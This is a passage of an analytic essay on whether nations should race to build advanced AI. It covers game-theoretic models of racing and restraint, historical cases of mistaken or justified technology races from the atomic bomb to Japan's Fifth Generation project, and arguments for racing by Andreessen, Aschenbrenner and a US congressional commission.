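The worked example contains one good argument for racing. If a rival races, joining in is better by 2 whether the risk of disaster is zero, 5 per cent or 15 per cent, because a country faces the same risk either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and each expects the other to keep accelerating. Under these conditions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Both players may deploy even though the expected result is negative, because each prefers a slim chance of controlling AGI to none. Tan expects that accidents short of a full catastrophe would not stop them either.

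This seems to contradict the finding of Abraham and colleagues that a large enough shared cost makes restraint stable. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race starts, while Tan models a race already under way. A shared danger can therefore be a good reason not to start a race even when it is a poor reason to drop out. However, the argument for staying in fails if dropping out makes the disaster much less likely, as in the 40 per cent example, and it weakens if second place is worth something. Tan's proposed remedies include having the winner share the prize and making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment.

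Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They think no rival is that certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. If they are right, a country partly controls q.

### How much safety a competitor gives up

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Each team has some capability at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

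A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if

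s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore afford safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, if the leader's capability is 1.4 and the follower's is 1.1, the lead is 0.3. With enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, leaving a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because its expected payoff from letting the leader win is also 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). At that level of enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader be completely safe. On this model, a large lead lets the leader take more care, as advocates of racing often hope, but so does having less fear of the other side.

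The average risk also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

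More teams usually means more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows someone is close behind cuts it to stay in front. Teams without this knowledge have less reason to cut safety. But teams in this model cannot make agreements or decline to build, and a team loses no more in a disaster than the benefit of a successful AI. The model describes how careful teams will be once they are committed to a race, but not whether they should enter one.

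More recent models suggest that secrecy can be dangerous too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI exceeds what safety research can handle. Racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low, and *pacing*, which means limiting the speed of development without stopping it, is the only one if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be stable. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model of two firms, slower information leads competitors to push the technology further, and the race always ends in disaster when trust is low.

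The difference probably lies in what people learn. News that a rival is close behind gives them a reason to hurry, while news that a rival is keeping its word gives them a reason to slow down. One announcement may give people both reasons to hurry and reasons to slow down. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability. Its competitor learns that hurrying is riskier, but also that the laboratory has probably reached an important milestone. Suppose the warning raises the competitor's estimate of the probability that the laboratory has reached the milestone from 20 to 70 per cent, and that hurrying is worth 10 more if it has. The news about the milestone then adds 5 to the expected value of hurrying, so the competitor will speed up unless the danger revealed by the warning reduces that value by more than 5.

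### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept two assumptions that racers make: that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first danger is war, because China would have reason to attack the data centres of an American project that could overcome its nuclear deterrent before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to. America might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely because the buildings and electricity supply would be so large. Or China might expect to win, but then the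 race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

A system that could defeat every army would also be a deadly threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. The sudden leap in ability that would make it decisive would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge could dominate their fellow citizens as well as foreign rivals, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

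Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone racer, 0 for a lone holder and 1 each if both race. If q is the chance that the rival races, holding is worth 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 2 − q, so a country should hold unless it is about 89 per cent sure that its rival will race. They infer that methods of checking an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the 15 per cent example was also a stag hunt, and there a country should race even if it puts the chance that its rival will race at only 21 per cent. A government that puts that chance at 50 per cent should therefore hold under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs but race under those in the 15 per cent example. Showing that the game is a stag hunt doesn't settle whether to race, because the choice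 depends on the size of the gaps between the payoffs as well as their order.

They also describe a case in which racing is the rational choice. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and believes that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, an outcome the United States considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned with survival would build and accept the 10 per cent risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, without anyone having to care more about humanity than about their own country.

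The argument is persuasive to someone who accepts all the dangers, but a leader could accept both assumptions and still think that control will be easy and that China won't attack. The danger to democracy may do little to deter the people making the decision, since some of them would gain the power.

### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before two self-interested states agreed to a moratorium. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. The stronger state is more likely to win, and racing improves either side's chances. Greater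 technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome depend more on luck.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. Racing against a rival that pauses raises that chance to 82 per cent, which is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.6. Pausing against a rival that races lowers it to 18 per cent, and reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent. That small gain in safety is worth the sacrifice only if C is above 8.9. In between, the states are in a stag hunt. The thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or luck matters more:

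| Evenly matched states | Racing is always better if C is below | Pausing is always better if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Uneven rivals behave differently. Suppose one state is far enough ahead that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, with W and σ as in the top row. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely, and the follower races because it has little to lose. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Above 3.6, both pause. In the model, the follower is more tempted than the leader to cut corners, which complicates the usual picture of a cautious follower trying to slow a reckless leader.

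When both sides "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely, so a pause is not quite a moratorium. The results therefore support careful development more directly than a ban, under which neither side would get the prize. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the game is played once and ends when one side wins, but the loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

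A government's choice depends on its own estimate of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising. They cite open letters from scientists, polls, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to create in 2024. This is evidence that more people are worried, but not that any government would now put the cost of a catastrophe at 1.6 times the value of victory, let alone 8.9. Roussel and colleagues think competition still prevails.

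### What the models need to be told

In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Katja Grace objected to comparing AI development to an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, one side can always get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person thinks Bob may sprint, so it would be safer to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how thick the ice is, how much a second runner adds to the strain, and what is left for people who arrive late. Grace argues that calling the situation a race doesn't settle these questions.

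Researchers have to get these quantities from outside the model. The most obvious is the chance of disaster, which Roussel and colleagues put at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. They note that typical forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 per cent, and that the higher figure includes other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. In the worked example, the race is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 15 per cent, so the advice can depend on what counts as a disaster.

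Surveys of the total risk cannot show how much one more racer would add, which is what a country needs to know when its rival is already racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds nothing, and they acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would change the game they model. The added risk could differ between countries, since a careless newcomer might add more than a cautious one.

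Winning a race is worth more to some people than to others. Grace points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. Roussel and colleagues admit that treating a country as a single player hides similar conflicts. An American president who faces an election within four years may care more about visible progress than about a risk that would fall on a successor. Racing can therefore be rational for the people who decide to race even when it is irrational for the country they represent.

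Rivals may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the American government puts it at 15 per cent and the Chinese government at 5 per cent, with the other payoffs as before. By its own estimate, China is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever America does. America is in a stag hunt and would hold if it expected China to hold, but if it understands how China sees the risk, it expects China to race and so races too. America would gain more by convincing the Chinese government of the danger than by promising to hold.

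## Did past technology races rest on true beliefs about the rival?

A government deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival is doing, usually from poor information. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that American experts have twice raced against an opponent who was barely competing, first for the atomic bomb and then for long-range missiles. Historians can now compare what the experts believed with what the other side was doing, and ask what would have happened if the United States had gone more slowly.

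### The German atomic bomb

Many of the physicists who pressed the American and British governments to work on an atomic bomb had fled Hitler, and they feared that Germany would build one first. They had some reason to, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

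Compton had no intelligence about German work. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton assumed the Germans were as clever and well informed as the Americans, which also helped him get more support for his own project. Wellerstein still thinks the fear of a German bomb was reasonable up to 1942, because the two countries had made similar progress until then.

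That same month, German officials and physicists concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium research cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single American test reactor held 100 tonnes. Popp and his co-authors think Germany could just conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940.

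The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He had a point, since spies can miss things. But failing to find a project is still evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger if the spies would probably have found a real one. Let p be the chance of a large German project before anyone looks, and m the chance that spies would miss it. If they look and find nothing, the chance becomes

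pm/(pm + 1 − p)

Suppose Groves began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that Germany had a real atomic bomb project, and that British spies would miss such a project one time in five. Their failure to find one should have lowered his estimate to about 17 per cent (0.1/0.6). A 17 per cent chance that Hitler had a real bomb project was still a good reason to carry on, though another year of finding nothing would have weakened it. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

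The scientists who asked for a race in 1939 were thinking of Germany. By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had employed nearly half a million people, but it had played no part in stopping a German bomb. The United States used its bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about how much they shortened the war. The historian Mark Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that without the German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

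If the Americans had held back on the atomic bomb in 1942, Germany would not have taken advantage of it. Nobody in Washington could have known that, and Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to press for a sprint that year. By late 1944 the fear of a German bomb had largely gone, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason. German officials had made the opposite mistake of thinking it very unlikely that anyone else would build a bomb during the war either.

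### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A group of American scientists and officials, led by the physicist Edward Teller, responded by calling for a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. They believed that the Soviet Union was bound to build one eventually, and that if America did not, it would become a second-class power or worse.

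The evidence that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb was mostly indirect. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 showed that Soviet physicists were good, but not that they were working on a hydrogen bomb. The test also frightened people more than it should have. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years and six weeks.

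The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. In October 1949 it advised against an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The members thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years, but they objected that it could destroy hundreds of square miles at once and would be useful mainly for killing civilians. They also wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

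Six of the eight committee members present wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build a hydrogen bomb. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they wrote, "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed inviting other countries to make the same promise. They thought this could work even without inspectors, since other countries would probably detect a test. The committee had already explained that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, so a country that did not test could hardly have had a hydrogen bomb it trusted.

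President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. According to an official who worked on the decision, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. The belief behind the race was true. The Russians were able to build the bomb and were also trying to. They had studied hydrogen bombs for years and began a high-priority programme at about the same time as the United States.

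Herbert York, the first director of America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. According to his *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, equivalent to 10 million tonnes of TNT, in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion but was no more powerful than the largest American atomic bomb. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

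York assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme. If that programme had taken two years and nine months, as the real one did from Truman's decision to the first explosion, it would have succeeded in the spring of 1956, about five months after the actual Soviet success. York thinks even this delay unlikely, because by 1953 the Americans had better computers and had already done some of the experiments. A few months would have made little difference anyway, since it takes years to turn a first test into a large stock of weapons. York thinks the Soviet bomb would more probably have come in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have had the American explosion to show them that a much better design existed.

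York had the advantage of hindsight, and his more hopeful version depends on how much Soviet scientists learned from the American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, recalled that a colleague accidentally poured their concentrated fallout sample down the drain. He also thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb were therefore probably right that the Soviet Union would exploit American restraint by continuing its own work. But they probably overestimated the danger to America, which already had hundreds of atomic bombs.

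### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, said the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many. Some officials feared it could then destroy America's bombers before they took off.

Some of the evidence was real, since the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. But some rested on Nikita Khrushchev's word, such as his announcement in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun. According to the CIA histories collected in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, analysts had very little information about how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying. Their main forecast, finished in early 1960, based its lower figure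 on what one factory could make and its higher figure on what two could make.

There were also signs that the forecast was wrong. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it had counted only 15. A large programme would have needed perhaps half a million construction workers, and nobody could see them. In April 1960 analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. The Air Force concluded that the search had missed the missiles. It consistently gave the highest estimates and had the most to gain from them, because it would operate America's own ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower estimates.

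| | Actual Soviet launchers | Launchers forecast by most agencies in early 1960 | Launchers forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Belfield and Ruhl quote a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear planner, which says this estimate found "exactly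 four" missiles. Later research supports that figure, but the analysts of 1961 were less certain. The United States had about 40 missiles at the time.

Better evidence also improved the forecasts. The new estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250. The analysts also explained their earlier error. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. The Soviet Union had put much more effort into shorter-range missiles, and 250 to 300 of these could reach targets in Europe and Asia.

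The scare led the American government to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes at once. Belfield and Ruhl argue that this brought forward the age of the ICBM, a weapon so fast that a president who hears of an incoming strike may have to choose a response within minutes. The resulting American lead may also have made the world less safe. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for having so few that could reach the United States from the Soviet Union.

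The Soviet Union could not have exploited a slower American programme before about 1962, because it had almost no launchers. That would have changed if the Americans had stopped altogether, since the Soviet Union had between 205 and 235 launchers by the middle of 1964, according to a later estimate in the State Department's records. The United States could have delayed its programme fairly safely by two or three years, but a ten-year delay might have been dangerous.

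### Germ weapons after the ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme gives the best reason to fear that a rival will cheat. President Nixon ended American work on germ weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Over the next two decades tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons.

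In this case the Soviet Union was both the side that raced and the side that cheated. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. They had some evidence, since the United States had run a large biological weapons programme for a quarter of a century and its abrupt decision to give up such weapons looked suspicious. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence added to the suspicion by using double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports of a secret programme, apparently to make it waste money.

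The Soviet belief that the United States still had a biological weapons programme was false. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. When Alibek toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, he found them abandoned or converted to other work and concluded that there was no American programme. But fear of one can't have been the only Soviet motive, since leading Soviet biologists had also told the government that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible and that the country was behind in the field.

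The Soviet biological weapons programme did the country little good. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war against the West, and they could not deter anyone because they were secret. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

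Anyone who had argued in 1972 that the Soviet Union would sign a ban on biological weapons and break it would have been right. The Soviet Union certainly exploited American and British restraint. Western officials suspected a weapons plant after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

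The convention made cheating easy. It has no inspectors, and complaints about suspected violations go to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members accepted such a weak treaty partly because the Soviet Union refused inspections and partly because Western governments thought germ weapons had little military value. Compliance would have been hard to check even with inspectors. Missile sites are large and fixed, but the tanks that grow anthrax can also grow bacteria for vaccines, which the convention allows.

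Finding nothing therefore meant very little in this case. Suppose a Western analyst in 1975 thought there was an even chance of a secret Soviet programme, and that Western intelligence would miss such a programme nine times out of ten. Finding nothing should then have lowered the analyst's estimate only from 50 to about 47 per cent, whereas it would have lowered Groves's to 17 per cent.

Inspections might have helped. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them, but they saw enough, including chambers for testing explosives with germs, to confirm much of what Pasechnik had said. The experts knew where to look only because he had told them. Verification of this kind probably needs both inspectors and informants, and even then it may not detect cheating until years later.

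Western governments survived the long Soviet deception because they had not relied on the treaty alone. Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because he thought nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack. The deception would have been far more dangerous if germ weapons could have defeated nuclear forces. The Soviet programme is a good reason to distrust an unverified promise, especially when a broken one could be fatal, but it does not show that the United States should have kept making germ weapons.

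### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason with large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take the lead in computing unless the United States responded with its own national effort.

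They had good evidence that Japan could do this kind of thing. Its carmakers had taken a large share of the American market. An earlier government project had helped Japanese companies catch up in chipmaking, and by the early 1980s they sold most of the world's newest memory chips. They had less evidence that the plan for the new computers would work. It relied on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and on special machines that would do this with many processors at once.

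Other governments hurried to respond. In 1983 the American military's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on projects such as self-driving vehicles and an electronic assistant for pilots. American computer companies set up a joint research firm in Texas. Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT, whose first phase was worth about 1.5 billion European currency units, with industry paying about half.

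The Japanese researchers built their parallel machines, which were fast at logic, but few people wanted them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that they could do most of the same work for less money, and the parallel machines never came close to conversing like a person. The project cost about $400 million, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

Japan was a real rival with a real project, but people abroad had mistaken its ambitious plan for a likely result. The American and European programmes still produced useful things. DARPA supported early parallel computers and speech recognition, and ESPRIT got European companies to work together. These may have been worth paying for even without a Japanese threat, but DARPA's programme came no closer to general machine intelligence than Japan's did.

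If other countries had held back, Japan would have had almost nothing to exploit. A country that waited ten years could have had the results for free. Japan did remain strong in memory chips and consumer electronics, and a government worried about losing ground to it would have done better to study those industries than to match its most futuristic project.

### Do people remember only the mistaken races?

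Belfield and Ruhl base their warning on the atomic bomb and the missile gap. They want governments to gather as much intelligence as they can about their rivals, assess it soberly and be sceptical of claims about a new gap. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a state actually faces. They accept that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm, but they worry particularly about artificial intelligence because software is hard to check. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom they cite, points out that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not exist. Khrushchev faked progress in missiles in much the same way.

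Two cases show that clever, well-meaning people can make this mistake, but not that they usually do. The cases people remember may also be misleading. Szilard and Ellsberg lived to regret their part in a race, and we now know from the archives that their rivals were behind. When hurrying prevents a defeat, the effort can later look unnecessary because the defeat never happened.

Britain benefited from hurrying to build radar. In 1935 its government feared German bombers, and engineers showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft. By the outbreak of war in 1939 Britain had about twenty radar stations along its coast, which helped the Royal Air Force win the Battle of Britain the next year. British planners had exaggerated how much damage German bombing would do, but they were right that the bombers would come. Radar also threatened nobody, so building it quickly did not worsen the security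 dilemma.

Sometimes people fail to notice a race that is happening. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be building a bomb, and he was right. German officials had much the same clue but missed its meaning. Their error is rarely cited as a mistake about an arms race, because Germany lost the war for other reasons and probably could not have built a bomb in time anyway.

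A fairer test would list every forecast of a rival's strength and compare it with what happened. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter did something like this in the 1970s for American forecasts of Soviet missiles. He found that after the missile gap, American analysts predicted too few Soviet missiles for most of the 1960s. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs and the United States about 1,050. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, uses Wohlstetter's work to reject the view that America was the main cause of the arms race. American analysts thus overestimated Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s and missiles around 1960, then underestimated missiles for years, perhaps because their earlier errors had embarrassed them.

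Even with a reliable count of false alarms, a government deciding how to respond to the next alarm would have to compare the harm of ignoring a real race with the harm of joining an imaginary one. If the first harm is 50 times the second, racing is the better bet whenever the chance that the rival is racing is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If the harms are equal, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Advocates of racing usually have a ratio like 50 to 1 in mind. But the ratio was much lower for Japan's computers, where ignoring a real race would have meant losing some sales, and for the hydrogen bomb, where atomic bombs would still have deterred an attack. It is also lower when the race itself creates a danger, as the nuclear races did.

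Governments can also investigate before they commit, or commit and keep checking, roughly as Belfield and Ruhl recommend. This works only if they are willing to slow down when they find the rival is behind. Groves did not slow down in 1944. The Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that there was no missile gap, but later approved a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense throughout, said that America had ended up with more nuclear weapons than it had planned or needed, because it had been unsure what the Soviet Union would build.

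## How do governments and their advisers argue for racing to advanced AI?

In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence officials and technology companies soon began to describe AI as a race. At first they used this argument mostly in debates over military budgets and the regulation of social media. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the rest, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but defined winning differently.

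### First to build it, or first to sell it

The investor Marc Andreessen made an early case for racing in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), an essay for his firm, a16z. He argued that AI will not kill everyone, wreck society, abolish work or cause ruinous inequality, and that existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with criminals. "The single greatest risk of AI", he wrote, "is that China wins global AI dominance". He expected China to control its own people with AI and to spread the same methods abroad through phone networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted companies to build AI aggressively without government interference and open-source AI to spread freely.

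Andreessen relies mainly on the premise that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. He sees almost no downside to speed because he has already dismissed most of the dangers of AI itself. The premise that a lead lasts is harder for him to defend, because earlier in the essay he writes that AI is only "math and code", that it will be everywhere, like air, and that companies get rich by selling a technology to everyone. If so, neither country could keep powerful AI to itself. He could answer that the important contest is over whose AI other countries install, and a government that has bought Chinese cameras and networks may well find them hard to replace. But winning those customers depends on price and service at least as much as on having the most capable model.

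In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead in superintelligence could matter this much because a billion automated scientists would complete decades of military research in that time. He expects the leader to be able to find a rival's nuclear submarines and disarm the rival.

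The coalition, however, had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A country with superintelligence might have designs for millions of drones and interceptors long before it had built them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce them quickly, and he thinks hacking alone might be enough. Either could happen, but the case for putting winning ahead of almost everything else depends on at least one of them.

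His first premise was a forecast, since he did not claim in 2024 that China was already racing to AGI. He thought its best models were about level with those of second-tier American laboratories. Once its government "wakes up", he argued, China could catch up by stealing American algorithms and building power stations faster. It had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

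Aschenbrenner also gives people who fear AI itself a reason to race. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more care. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful" because either side could secretly restart its programme and win within months. Cold War treaties were more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on AI, and in return America would share the benefits and leave China alone. But China would have to rely on a promise that nobody could then force America to keep, the kind of agreement Hobbes thought weakest.

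In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for their supplies. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted that the commission's report, almost 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. The commission never stated the premise its argument depended on, that a rival was racing too. The Manhattan Project offers a parallel the commission probably did not intend, since fear of a German bomb drove the project and Germany never came close to building one.

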